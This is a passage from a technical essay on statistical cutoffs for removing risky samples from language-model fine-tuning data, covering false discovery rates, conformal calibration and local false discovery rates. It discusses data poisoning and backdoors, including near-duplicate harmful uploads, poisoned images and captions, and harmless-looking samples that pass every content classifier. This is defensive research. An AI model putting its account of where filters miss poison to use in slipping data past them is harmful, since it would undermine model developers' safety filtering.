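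When nothing is known about the dependence, the guarantee is much weaker. The upper bound on the FDR grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 samples. At a nominal 10%, the bound becomes 96%, which is almost no protection. To bring the bound back to 10%, the developer would need to run the procedure at about 1%. This is called the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. In the invented dataset, the filter would then catch about 32 risky samples instead of 94.

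Researchers rarely apply the full correction for dependence. Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, note that it is known to be necessary only in specially constructed cases, and that in simulations of more realistic cases the ordinary procedure usually stays within its limit. They still consider it risky to use that procedure without a proof. Their own method requires the user to state which p-values might depend on each other, and then controls the FDR whatever form that dependence takes. Its fastest version typically finishes within seconds, even with up to a million tests.

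The new method suits data with near-duplicates, since a developer can group samples with similar text and treat different groups as independent. If the ordinary procedure flags at most one sample per group, the new method flags the same samples. It is likely to catch fewer harmful samples than the ordinary procedure when many flagged samples share a group, as they would if an attacker uploaded hundreds of variations on one harmful example.

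Dependence also makes the share of false flags in a single run less predictable, even where the average stays within the limit. This matters to a developer who filters only one dataset, once. Suppose that 50 of the benign samples are copies of one instruction and all get the same score. In about one in 600 datasets, that score will be high enough for the procedure to flag all 50. In those datasets, the extra flags also loosen the cutoff slightly, and about 67 of 173 flags (39%) are false.

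### What the limit leaves in the data

The main objection to this approach is that the FDR counts only mistakes on benign samples. A filter that flags nothing has an FDR of zero. In the invented dataset, the procedure keeps the FDR within the chosen limit but leaves more than half of the risky samples in the training data.

The procedure catches far fewer risky samples when the score separates the groups poorly, because it can then keep false flags rare only by flagging almost nothing. At Reddy and colleagues' AUROC of 0.865, the procedure set to 10% would usually catch no more than two or three of the 200 risky samples, while removing the top 20% would catch about 150.

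Tests on language-model data show the same pattern. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, used the procedure at 10% to identify documents that a model had been trained on. They drew collections of 30 to 100 documents, 1,000 collections for each setting, from three datasets. In the main tests, the measured FDR stayed below 10% every time, though it exceeded 10% in one further test where they deliberately skewed the comparison data. The share of training documents found varied far more:

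| Documents | AUROC of the score | Share of training documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.755 | 11–13% at most |
| Synthetic educational text | 0.848 | less than a third |
| Medical questions and answers | 0.970 | about 75% when half were training documents, over 90% when more were |

At least 10% of the documents in these collections came from the training data. Risky samples are harder to find under the same limit if they make up only 2% of the data, as in the invented dataset.

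Geneticists accept misses of this kind because a short list of good leads is useful to them even if it is incomplete. In a prostate cancer study that Efron analysed, about 422 of 6,033 genes probably differed between patients and healthy men, but the procedure at 10% reported only 60. Misses are a bigger problem for a safety filter, because the model is then trained on the risky samples that the filter missed.

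A developer could respond by choosing a higher rate. Efron notes that statisticians have never agreed on a standard value for q, and low values make most sense where each false flag leads to an expensive experiment. Deleting a benign sample may do little harm. At a rate of 50%, the procedure would catch about 160 of the 200 risky samples and discard about 155 benign ones, which is less than 2% of the benign data. That is a reasonable trade for many developers, but it depends on a good score. At an AUROC of 0.865, the same rate would catch only about 17 risky samples. The procedure also doesn't limit how many risky samples remain in the data.

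### Reversing the null hypothesis

A more direct approach is to change the null hypothesis to "this sample is risky". The p-value is then the probability that a risky sample would score at least as low as the one observed. The filter keeps a sample only if its score is low enough to reject that hypothesis, and the procedure limits the share of risky samples among those it keeps.

Jin and Candès suggest this use for medicine, where a model might set aside low-risk patients so that doctors can examine the rest. There it makes sense to limit the share of high-risk patients among those set aside. Two papers describe filters with similar aims for training data, though neither addresses safety. *Knockoffs-SPR* (2023) selects samples in a way that limits the share with wrong labels, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) does the same for labels written by an AI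 model.

The rate now needs a different scale. Only 2% of the invented dataset is risky, so a developer who allowed 10% of the kept samples to be risky could keep everything. A useful limit has to be well below 2%. The table shows the cutoffs that meet three such limits when the score distributions and the number of risky samples are known:

| Risky share allowed among kept samples | Cutoff | Risky left in | Benign removed |
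|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.31 | 49 | 104 |
| 0.2% | 1.68 | 19 | 455 |
| 0.1% | 1.30 | 9 | 954 |

The uncorrected procedure reaches the middle row when q is 10%. Its FDR is q times the share of samples for which the null hypothesis is true. That share is now 2%, so the FDR is 0.2%. Storey's correction would remove this hidden safety margin and, at a nominal 10%, certify the whole dataset. To set the limit deliberately, a developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many samples are risky.

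Reversing the null hypothesis can't make up for a weak score, but it makes the filter miss fewer risky samples and discard more benign ones. At an AUROC of 0.865, a limit of 0.2% would leave about 9 risky samples in the data and discard about 5,500 of the 9,800 benign ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful the discarded data was.

The hardest requirement to meet is a set of known risky samples that represents the ones in the data. Testing the original null hypothesis requires only benign examples for comparison, which a developer can collect in large numbers. Testing the reversed one requires the distribution of risky scores, especially its lower end, where risky samples look most harmless. Labeling 1,500 random samples would yield about 30 risky ones. The cutoff at a nominal 10% would then usually be their second-lowest score, so one or two unusual samples could determine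 how much of the dataset the developer keeps.

Taking risky samples from a public collection of harmful requests takes less work, but the limit then applies only to risky samples that score like the ones in the collection. It would not cover harmless-looking ones, such as the identity samples of Qi and colleagues. Labels are even harder to get if the developer defines risk by effect on the trained model, because this method needs a label for each sample and the effect of a single sample is usually too small to measure.

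## Calibrate the cutoff on samples of known status

Unlike the invented dataset, real scores don't come with exact p-values, so a developer has to estimate them. Fitting a curve to the benign scores is risky because the cutoff lies far out in the upper tail, where there are few samples to check the fit. In conformal calibration, the developer instead sets aside n samples known to be benign, scores them the same way as the data, and ranks each new sample's score among theirs.

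### A p-value from a rank

The conformal p-value of a sample with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 999 benign samples, and 14 of them score at least as high as the new sample. The p-value is 15/1,000, or 0.015. If none do, the p-value is 1/1,000, the smallest this calibration set can give.

These p-values are valid if the calibration samples and the new sample are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. The proof uses only ranks:

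1. Suppose the new sample is benign and no two scores are equal. Sort all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest.
2. Because the samples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions.
3. In position k, it has k − 1 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is k/(n + 1).
4. The chance of a p-value of k/(n + 1) or less is therefore exactly k/(n + 1). For a limit t that falls between two of these values, the chance is slightly below t.

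Tied scores count as "at least as high", which can only make the p-value larger. The added 1 in the formula counts the new sample. Without it, a benign sample that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, and the procedure would flag it however low the target rate was set. With 999 calibration samples, about ten of the 9,800 benign samples in the invented dataset would be flagged this way.

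The proof holds for scores of any distribution and quality. Even random scores give valid p-values, although the procedure would then flag almost nothing. But the scoring has to treat calibration samples and new samples alike. Bates and colleagues fit the score on one part of the clean data and calibrate on another, because a model often scores the samples it was fitted to differently from new ones.

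The filter of Choi and colleagues computes its scoring direction from the fine-tuning data, so if the calibration samples were left out of that computation, their scores would not be comparable to those of the fine-tuning samples. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) allows scores learned from the data as long as the calibration scores and the scores of the benign fine-tuning samples stay exchangeable. Pooling the calibration samples with the fine-tuning data before computing the direction would achieve that.

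### One calibration set for 10,000 samples

The p-values are not independent, because the filter compares every sample with the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration samples, the p-values of any two benign samples have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 when n is 1,000.

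Even a correlation this small can distort the result of a test that combines evidence from thousands of samples. For example, a provider might use Fisher's combination test to check whether an uploaded dataset contains any outliers and therefore needs filtering. If the dataset is large and three times the size of the calibration set, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

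The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps its limit. Bates and colleagues derive this from the positive dependence of the p-values, but there is also a more direct argument. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe the procedure as a search that starts with the lowest cutoff and raises it one sample at a time. With C calibration samples and R of the m new samples above the cutoff, the estimated share of false flags is

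(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + C) / R.

The search stops as soon as this estimate is q or less, and the filter flags the new samples that remain.

To see why the true rate stays within the limit, let V be the number of benign new samples above the cutoff, and consider how the ratio V/(1 + C) changes as the cutoff rises. If m₀ of the new samples are benign, the ratio starts at m₀/(n + 1). Each time the cutoff passes a benign sample, that sample is equally likely to be any of the V + C benign samples that were above the cutoff. With probability V/(V + C) it is a new sample, and the ratio falls to (V − 1)/(1 + C). Otherwise it is a calibration sample, and the ratio rises to V/C. The probability-weighted average of these two outcomes is V/(1 + C), the ratio before the cutoff passed the sample.

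So the ratio has no tendency to rise, and once the calibration samples run out it can only fall. Its expected value when the search stops is at most m₀/(n + 1). At that point (1 + C)/R is at most q(n + 1)/m, and the false discovery proportion is V/R, the product of the two ratios. Its expected value is therefore at most

m₀/(n + 1) × q(n + 1)/m = q × m₀/m,

the same limit as for independent p-values. Storey's correction also keeps its limit with conformal p-values, as Bates and colleagues prove, although it can fail under other kinds of positive dependence.

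### How many calibration samples the procedure needs

To flag k of m samples at rate q, the procedure needs p-values of k × q/m or less, and no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). The calibration set must therefore satisfy

n + 1 ≥ m / (k × q).

On the invented dataset, the procedure set to 10% flags about 104 of 10,000 samples. This requires p-values near 0.001, and so at least roughly 960 calibration samples. Flagging only ten samples would require 9,999 calibration samples, and flagging one would require 99,999, however extreme the risky samples' scores were. The minimum depends on the share of the data that the filter flags, so a larger dataset with the same share of risky samples needs no more calibration samples. The minimum drops to 63 at a looser rate of 50%, where the procedure flags about 315 samples.

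These minimums are too small to work well. With 1,000 calibration samples, the procedure can flag samples only if at least 100 new ones score higher than every calibration sample. In about 60% of runs, one calibration sample scores too high for that, and the procedure flags nothing. In the other runs, the cutoff tends to be too low, and about one flag in seven is false. The average share of false flags across all runs is still below 10%, because a run with no flags counts as zero.

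The next table shows how this improves with size for the invented dataset and a rate of 10%. The exact p-values gave a cutoff of 3.08, and the last column shows the typical relative error in an estimate of how often benign samples score above it.

| Calibration samples | Fewest flags possible | Calibration scores expected above 3.08 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 991 | 0.1 | no useful estimate |
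| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 104 | 10% |

So a developer needs about as many calibration samples as samples to filter to set a dependable cutoff at this rate. Reading 10,000 samples at one a minute would take 167 hours. Taking calibration samples from a trusted public dataset is quicker, but they are useful only if they score like the benign samples in the data being filtered.

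### The average and the set in hand

The proof averages over calibration sets, but most developers will make one set and keep using it. Bates and colleagues show that the share of benign samples with a p-value of α or less varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 100 calibration samples and α at 10%, this share averages 9.9%, but it exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. Smaller values of α need larger sets. With 1,600 samples and α at 1%, the share still exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets. A provider that calibrated on such a set would have the same excess error rate on every upload it screened.

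Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising each p-value by enough to make it valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration samples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. In general, the smallest adjusted p-value with n calibration samples is about 4.6/n. To reach the p-values near 0.001 that the invented dataset requires, the developer would need at least 4,400 calibration samples instead of 960. The limit on the FDR would then hold for nine calibration sets out of ten, though it would still apply to the average over the datasets that the developer filters with that set.

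### Labelling a random part of the data

A set of benign samples from elsewhere may not score like the benign samples in the data. Conformal selection, the method of Jin and Candès, avoids this problem if the developer can label a random part of the dataset itself. The labelled part contains samples of both kinds. The p-value of an unlabelled sample counts only the benign labelled samples that score at least as high, but it divides by the total number of labelled samples plus one:

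p = (1 + number of benign labelled samples scoring at least as high) / (n + 1).

Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values keeps the FDR at or below q if labelled and unlabelled samples are exchangeable, which choosing the labelled samples at random guarantees. Near-duplicates weaken other guarantees, but with a random draw this one still holds on average over runs, because each copy of an instruction is equally likely to be labelled.

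Suppose the developer has 11,000 samples with 2% risky, and labels 1,000 at random. About 980 of those are benign, and about six of the 980 score above 2.5. Of the remaining 10,000 samples, about 199 score above 2.5. The estimated share of false flags at that cutoff is

(10,000 / 1,001) × (1 + 6) / 199 ≈ 35%,

and the true share is 31%. When many samples are risky, fewer of the labelled ones are benign and the p-values shrink accordingly, so the method needs no separate correction for the benign share.

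Conformal selection does not make estimates from a small calibration set more precise. It also needs a label for each individual sample, which is hard to get when risk is defined as the sample's effect on the trained model.

It also requires the developer to settle on a score before using the calibration labels. Gui and colleagues relax this requirement with a method that screens samples one at a time, starting with the least suspicious. The developer can use each screened sample to refit the score and reorder the remaining samples, and the FDR limit still holds if each new ordering uses only the information the method allows at that step. This could help a developer who has a poor initial risk score and few labels for improving it.

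### Choosing the cutoff after looking

These guarantees all assume that the developer fixes q in advance. But someone who sets q to 5% and gets only three flags will be tempted to try 10%. Song and colleagues simulated this on drug data, starting with q at 5% and raising it in steps of 5 points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of wrong selections was higher than the q at which they stopped.

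Their alternative is an upper bound on the false discovery proportion that holds for every cutoff at once, so the developer can look at all the cutoffs before choosing. It also applies to the single run in hand. The method relies on the fact that the ranks of benign samples among calibration samples have the same joint distribution whatever the score, which means that a computer can simulate them:

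1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1. Treat the first n as calibration scores and the other m as new samples, all of them benign.
2. Compute the m p-values, and record what share of them is at or below each value t.
3. Repeat many times, and find a curve G(t) that lies above the whole record in 90% of the draws.
4. In the real data, count the samples R(t) with p-values of t or less. The share of false flags among them is at most m × G(t)/R(t).

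With 90% probability, the bound in the last step holds for all values of t at once. Song and colleagues shape the curve to be tighter for small p-values, where cutoffs usually lie. They tighten it further by estimating how many samples are benign and by using the fact that each additional flag adds at most one false flag. For example, if 100 flags include at most 20 false ones, then 110 flags include at most 30.

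In tests on synthetic data with 1,000 calibration samples and 1,000 new samples, 10% of them outliers, the bound held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs. On a dataset of 30,060 drug-target pairs, it held in 92 of 100 runs. The intended rate was 90%.

The bound is loose at any single cutoff, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented dataset with 10,000 calibration samples, the bound is roughly 50% at a cutoff of 2.5, while the true share of false flags is 31%. The ordinary procedure works better for a developer who is sure to stick to one rate. The bound is useful for a developer who wants to compare cutoffs or needs to make a claim about the specific dataset that will train the model.

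### Tests on toxic text and training data

The closest applications of calibrated cutoffs are selecting toxic text for review, identifying training data, and detecting poisoned images. None involves removing risky samples from a language model's fine-tuning data, but they show how calibrated cutoffs behave on real scores.

In *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025), Hao, Liao and colleagues used conformal selection to pick out moderately toxic texts for human review, leaving clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones to automatic processing. They set a 30% limit on the share of wrong selections and tested the method on two collections of text. The share averaged 29.1% and 28.9% over 500 runs, and the method found 57.5% and 51.2% of the moderately toxic texts. The calibration texts came from the same collections as the texts to be selected, which is the easiest case.

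Their simulations also show that combining selections can push the error rate above the limit set for each one. Selecting a middle range means meeting two conditions, which can be done by running a separate selection for each condition and keeping the overlap. With a 30% limit on each selection, 37.7% of the overlap was wrong, compared with 28.7% for their combined score. The same could happen to a developer who flags only the samples on which two separately calibrated filters agree, because the overlap can lose a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones.

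Liu and colleagues calibrated on text that a model was known not to have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. In one test, they set a 5% limit on the share of texts wrongly identified as training data, out of all texts identified as such. The actual share was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier detector that compares each text with synthetic variants of it. The limit held when the calibration set was a tenth the size of the test set, though results varied less from run to run with larger sets.

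As in the tests by Niu and colleagues, the method stayed within the limit but missed many of the training texts. For one model, it found between 1.7% and 5.9% of them at a 10% limit, depending on the score, and between 29% and 53% at a 30% limit.

### Tests on poisoned images

Two detectors from 2026 look for backdoors, which are poisoned training images that teach a model to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. Both calibrate on 100 samples. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could flag almost nothing with that few, and neither detector uses it.

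*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's predictions change. Predictions for poisoned images change less, because the planted pattern dominates them. The detector flags images whose change falls below a cutoff, which is set so that about 5% of a sample of 100 clean images fall below it. Across four datasets with different class balances, it caught 84.5% to 100% of the poisoned images, but it also flagged 1.2% to 31.2% of the clean ones, when it should have flagged about 5%.

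Under the Beta distribution of Bates and colleagues, a calibration set of 100 would give a rate above 15% less than one time in 500, so an unlucky set does not explain the highest of these rates. A more likely cause is that the detector first trains a model on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so clean images in the dataset may change less than clean calibration images and look poisoned. The ranks would then no longer be exchangeable.

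Lin and colleagues also state that the false-flag rate for any given calibration set is at most α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6% here. But under the Beta distribution, about 44% of calibration sets would give a rate above 6%.

A 5% false-positive rate would in any case be too high when poisoned images are rare. In their attack tests, poisoning 0.3% of the images could be enough to install a backdoor. At that share, flagging 5% of clean images produces about 17 false flags for each poisoned image.

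Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, reverse the null hypothesis to limit misses. Their detector works on image-caption pairs, 0.5% of which were poisoned. It first finds the 100 pairs whose captions fit their images worst and treats them as known poison. It then keeps an undecided pair only if its caption is unusually different from those 100 captions. If the 100 pairs are exchangeable with the other poisoned pairs, the chance of keeping a poisoned pair stays below a chosen level.

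Averaged over nine attacks, filtering cut the attack success rate from 80.37% to 0.12%. The model's accuracy on clean images was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data only. At a cutoff strict enough to catch every poisoned pair, the detector flagged 5.79% of benign pairs on average, and 15.44% for the hardest attack. But finding that cutoff requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so these two figures measure how well the score separates poisoned pairs from benign ones, not how well the calibration works.

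The guarantee assumes that the 100 reference pairs represent all the poisoned pairs, which is doubtful. They are the most suspicious pairs in the dataset, not a random sample of the poison, so subtler poisoned pairs may not resemble them. In these attacks, the poisoned captions were similar to one another because they all named the same target. But risky fine-tuning samples can be as different as bank robbery instructions and insecure code, so 100 of the most obvious ones would not represent the rest well.

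## Estimate each sample's probability of being risky and weigh the costs

A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the flagged samples as a group, so the weakest flags can be wrong far more often than the limit if the strongest are wrong less often. A developer who knew each sample's probability of being risky could decide whether to remove it by comparing the expected harm of keeping it with the loss from removing it.

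Statisticians estimate such probabilities with empirical Bayes. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires someone to supply a prior probability, but with thousands of similar cases, statisticians can estimate the prior from the data. In Efron's example from the prostate cancer study, 17 of the 6,033 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all the genes had no link to the disease and their scores followed a standard normal distribution, about 2.7 of them should score in that range. So about 2.7 of the 17, or 16%, probably have no link. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the linked genes score, because the 17 is an observed count. Applying the method to fine-tuning data is still a proposal.

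### The two-groups model

The two-groups model assumes that every score comes from one of two distributions. A share π of the samples is risky, and their scores have density f₁(s), meaning their relative frequency near the score s. The other samples are benign, and their scores have density f₀(s). The density of all the scores together is

f(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sample with score s is benign is the benign part of this sum divided by the whole:

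lfdr(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) / f(s).

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a sample with a given score is benign. In the invented dataset, at a score of 2, benign samples contribute 0.98 × 0.0540 = 0.0529 to the density and risky samples contribute 0.02 × 0.2420 = 0.0048. The local rate is 0.0529/0.0577, or 92%. A sample with this score has a p-value of 0.023 but only an 8% chance of being risky. That chance is 65% at a score of 3 and reaches 80% at about 3.26.

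A sample's probability of being benign can be read as a frequency, even though each sample either is risky or isn't. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) show in *A frequentist local false discovery rate* that it is the expected share of benign samples among those with about the same score. They point out that it suits only someone who knows nothing else about the sample. Suppose a sample with a score of 2 comes from a source where 20% of the data is risky, and risky and benign samples each have the same score distribution there as elsewhere. Its chance of being risky is then 53%, rather than the 8% estimated from the score alone. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (2026) describes a version in which the benign share and the second distribution both vary with other known features, which would suit a dataset merged from several sources.

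### The average flag and the last one

The false discovery rate beyond a cutoff is the average of the local false discovery rates of the flagged samples. The sample right at the cutoff is the least suspicious of them, so its local rate is higher than the average. At a cutoff of 3.26, the local rate is 20%, but only about 6% of flagged samples are false positives.

A limit on the average chance that a removed sample is benign still allows a much higher chance at the cutoff. With a 10% limit, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure puts the cutoff near 3.08, where a sample has a 30% chance of being benign. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper with a 5% limit. In some settings, the discovery closest to the cutoff was false more than 30% of the time.

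### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose that keeping a risky sample costs c times as much as removing a benign one. Keeping a sample with score s then has an expected cost of (1 − lfdr(s)) × c, and removing it has an expected cost of lfdr(s) × 1. The developer should remove the sample when

(1 − lfdr(s)) × c > lfdr(s),

which is the same as lfdr(s) < c/(1 + c). If the two mistakes cost the same, the filter removes every sample that is more likely risky than benign. If a miss costs 50 times as much, it removes every sample with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being risky.

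For the invented dataset, this gives the cutoff directly:

s = (4.5 + ln(49/c)) / 3.

The 49 is the number of benign samples per risky sample, and the 3 is the distance between the two means. The cutoff is 2.80 when the costs are equal and 1.49 when their ratio is 50.

Efron reported genes with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less, a cutoff he called subjective. It is the right cutoff if a false lead is four times as bad as a missed gene. A safety filter would normally need to treat missing a risky sample as worse than removing a safe one.

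The table compares the rules on the invented dataset, assuming the score distributions are known. The fifth column gives the cost ratio c at which each cutoff would be best. The last column gives the total cost at c = 50, counting each false flag as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Rule | Cutoff | Risky removed | Benign removed | Ratio that justifies it | Total cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 0 | 0 | none | 10,000 |
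| Remove the top 20% | 0.90 | 196 | 1,804 | about 300 | 2,004 |
| Cost rule, ratio of 50 | 1.49 | 187 | 663 | 50 | 1,313 |
| At most 0.2% of kept samples risky | 1.68 | 181 | 455 | 29 | 1,405 |
| FDR of 50% | 2.15 | 160 | 155 | 7 | 2,155 |
| Cost rule, equal costs | 2.80 | 116 | 25 | 1 | 4,225 |
| FDR of 10% | 3.08 | 94 | 10 | 0.4 | 5,310 |
| Local rate of at most 20% | 3.26 | 80 | 5 | 0.25 | 6,005 |
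| 95% chance that at most 10% of flags are false | 3.30 | 76 | 5 | 0.2 | 6,205 |

Any cutoff implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false flag is, even if the developer never considers it. In this example, an FDR limit of 10% makes sense only if a false flag is more than twice as bad as a miss, and few people who filter data for safety would accept that if asked. Removing the top 20% makes sense if a miss is about 300 times as bad as a false flag, but that figure depends on the dataset. If 2,000 of the 10,000 samples were risky, removing the top 20% would imply a ratio of only about 1.4, so a developer who always removes a fixed share treats a miss as far worse in one dataset than in another.

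Nobody knows the true ratio, so the developer has to use judgement, although measuring how much removing data hurts can narrow the range. On the invented dataset, a moderate error does little damage. If the developer uses 50 and the true ratio is 25 or 100, the total cost is about 8% higher than it would have been with the true ratio. If the true ratio is 5 or 500, the total cost roughly doubles.

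A harder problem is that the rule counts the harm from each missed sample separately. If a few risky samples are enough to undo a model's safety training, the harm from a miss depends on how many others get through, and removing 187 of 200 might achieve much less than the table suggests. A single ratio also gives every risky sample the same weight, whether it explains how to rob a bank or contains one careless line of code.

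### Estimating the curves

A real dataset comes with scores but without π, f₀ or f₁. You can calculate the local rate from the overall density, the benign density and the benign share, without knowing the risky density.

The overall density is the easiest part to estimate. Efron divides the scores into narrow bins, counts the samples in each, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. In simulations with 1,500 scores and a known benign distribution, his estimate of the local rate at a score of 3 was typically within 0.01 of the true value of 0.12.

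A developer can estimate the benign density in two ways. One is to score a set of clean samples, as in conformal calibration, and fit a curve to their scores. The other is to estimate it from the centre of the unlabelled scores, which gives what Efron calls an empirical null. Geneticists can often derive the density from theory instead, because they build their test statistics to follow a standard normal distribution when a gene has no effect. No such theory exists for risk scores.

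One way to fit an empirical null is central matching, which Won, Lim and colleagues (2013), in *Monotone false discovery rate*, describe in two steps: fit the overall density, then fit a normal curve to its centre. The second step relies on the assumption that nearly all the scores around the peak come from benign samples. If benign scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then near the peak

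log f(s) ≈ constant − (s − μ)² / (2σ²),

which is a parabola. Its highest point gives the mean, its curvature gives the standard deviation, and its height gives the benign share.

Efron's examples show how much can depend on this. In a study of HIV patients, central matching gave a mean of −0.11, a standard deviation of 0.75 and a benign share of 93%. With the theoretical mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the same fit gave an impossible benign share of 120%. Switching to the empirical null raised the number of genes flagged by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from 22 to 180 in the HIV study, but lowered it from 107 to zero in a breast cancer study. Choosing between a local rate and an FDR limit made much less difference in the prostate study, where they flagged 51 and 60 genes respectively.

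The empirical null is less precise because it estimates more quantities from the same data. In Efron's simulations, the typical relative error in the local rate at a score of 3 rose from 8% to 25%.

### Inferring the tail from the centre

In comments published with Efron's paper, several statisticians objected to this step. Benjamini, in his *Comment* (2008), called it "very precarious" to infer the tail of the benign distribution from its centre. He found that the researchers who prepared Efron's datasets had dropped many genes before the analysis. In the breast cancer study, they measured 5,361 genes and analysed 3,226. Such selection can change the shape of the centre without changing the tail to match. A developer who has already removed duplicates or filtered the data with a content classifier has made a similar selection.

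Efron accepted the danger in his *Rejoinder* (2008). He agreed that finding the right theoretical distribution would be better, but called this "the counsel of perfection" and said it was often unattainable. For risk scores, the realistic alternative is to use a set of clean samples.

In his *Comment* (2008), Cai noted that one of Efron's fitting methods seemed quite sensitive to which interval counts as the centre. He added that when non-null cases (here, risky samples) are common, these estimates generally don't converge to the right answer however much data there is. The invented dataset is an easy case, because only about one sample in 4,000 is risky at a score of 0. Reddy and colleagues' AUROC of 0.865 corresponds to means 1.56 apart. If the invented dataset had that gap and 40% of its samples were risky, one in six samples at the centre of the benign distribution would be risky, and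 the fitted benign curve would include many of them.

Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, proved such a limit for null scores that are normal with unknown mean and standard deviation, letting the other scores follow any distribution. If the number of non-null cases among n is well above the order of n/log(n), no method can both control the FDR and find as many non-null cases as a method given the null distribution. They consider the usual practice questionable once about 10% of the cases are non-null.

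Their result allows non-null scores on both sides of the centre. Risky samples should mostly score high, so the left half of the distribution is nearly pure, and a developer can learn the benign scores from there. Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, do this without assuming a normal distribution. If benign scores are symmetric around zero, there are as many of them near −s as near s, so

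lfdr(s) ≤ f(−s) / f(s).

The right side involves only the overall density, and in the invented dataset the bound is almost exact. But the bound requires benign scores to be distributed symmetrically. Scores from a content classifier don't meet this requirement because they run from 0 to 1 and most benign samples are packed near 0, which leaves no left half to mirror. A score that measures movement along a direction, like DataShield's, is more likely to be symmetric, although it wasn't designed to be.

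### What a histogram cannot settle

Knowing the overall density exactly is not enough to determine the null and non-null groups, because, as Efron notes, part of the non-null distribution can always be moved into the null one without changing the total. Xiang and colleagues show that this is still true when the null is symmetric. Their bound is identifiable because it assigns as much of the data as possible to the null group.

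For a safety filter, the local rate measures whether a sample belongs to the main body of scores, which is not the same as whether it is harmless. Qi and colleagues' ten identity samples passed every content classifier the researchers tried. If a dataset contained hundreds of such samples with low scores, they would fall in the central peak and the fit would treat them as benign.

The estimate of the benign share is uncertain. Rice and Spiegelhalter (*Comment*, 2008) reanalysed Efron's data with a simpler model, in which the local rate is exactly 1 in the middle and falls on each side. Their local rates agreed closely with his in the tails, but they estimated that 1.7% of the genes in the prostate study were non-null, compared with his 7%.

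Efron could treat the benign share as the least important part of the model because, when nearly everything is null and the cutoff is at a local rate of 20%, estimating the share at 93% instead of 98% changes that rate by only about one percentage point. The share matters more when missing a risky sample is 50 times as bad as removing a benign one. The decision then depends on whether a sample's chance of being risky is above or below 2%, and the error in the estimated share can be about that large. If the developer of the invented dataset estimates the benign share at 100% instead of 98%, the cutoff moves from 1.49 to 1.73. If the estimate is 96%, every sample seems to have at least a 2.04% chance of being risky, so the rule removes the entire dataset.

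Where the cutoff falls also changes which part of the fit matters. Benjamini objected that densities are hardest to estimate in the far tail, where analysts of genetic data usually need them. A safety filter with a high cost ratio has its cutoff much closer to the centre, where there are plenty of samples but the risky ones are hard to detect. Between scores of 1.4 and 1.6, the invented dataset has about 254 benign samples and 5 risky ones. Chance alone makes the total in that range vary by about 16, so the histogram can't show whether the 5 risky samples exist. A developer can get a more exact estimate by assuming a shape for the risky distribution, but the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption.

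### Making risk rise with the score

The cost rule reduces to a single cutoff only if the local rate falls steadily as the score rises. Won and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s) always increases with the score. The ratio does increase in the invented dataset, because each extra point of score multiplies the odds of risk by about 20.

An estimated curve can wiggle even if the true one doesn't. Rice and Spiegelhalter gave an example in which the better of two schools was reported as an outlier and the worse one wasn't. They also worried that analysts could adjust the method's many settings until they got the results they wanted. Won and colleagues repair the wiggles by averaging neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In their simulations, this reduced the estimates' variability and bias.

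Sometimes the true curve isn't monotone, and forcing it to be monotone hides a real problem. Cai argues that samples should be ranked by local rate rather than by how extreme their scores are. In one of his examples, 80% of the scores are null, 15% centre on −3 and 5% centre on 4. A score of −2 is then a better discovery than a score of 3, although its p-value is 15 times as large. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal in fine-tuning data, where samples in the middle of a ranking did more damage than those at the top. A local rate fitted without the monotone condition could in principle flag a middle band and keep the top. However, the band would have to show up as a bump in the overall distribution, and a score can misrank samples without producing one.

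### A cutoff with a guarantee for the last flag

Soloff and colleagues avoid fitting curves by working with p-values. For m samples and a chosen limit ℓ on the local rate, their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and subtracts k × ℓ/m from the p-value in position k. It then flags every sample up to the position where the result is lowest.

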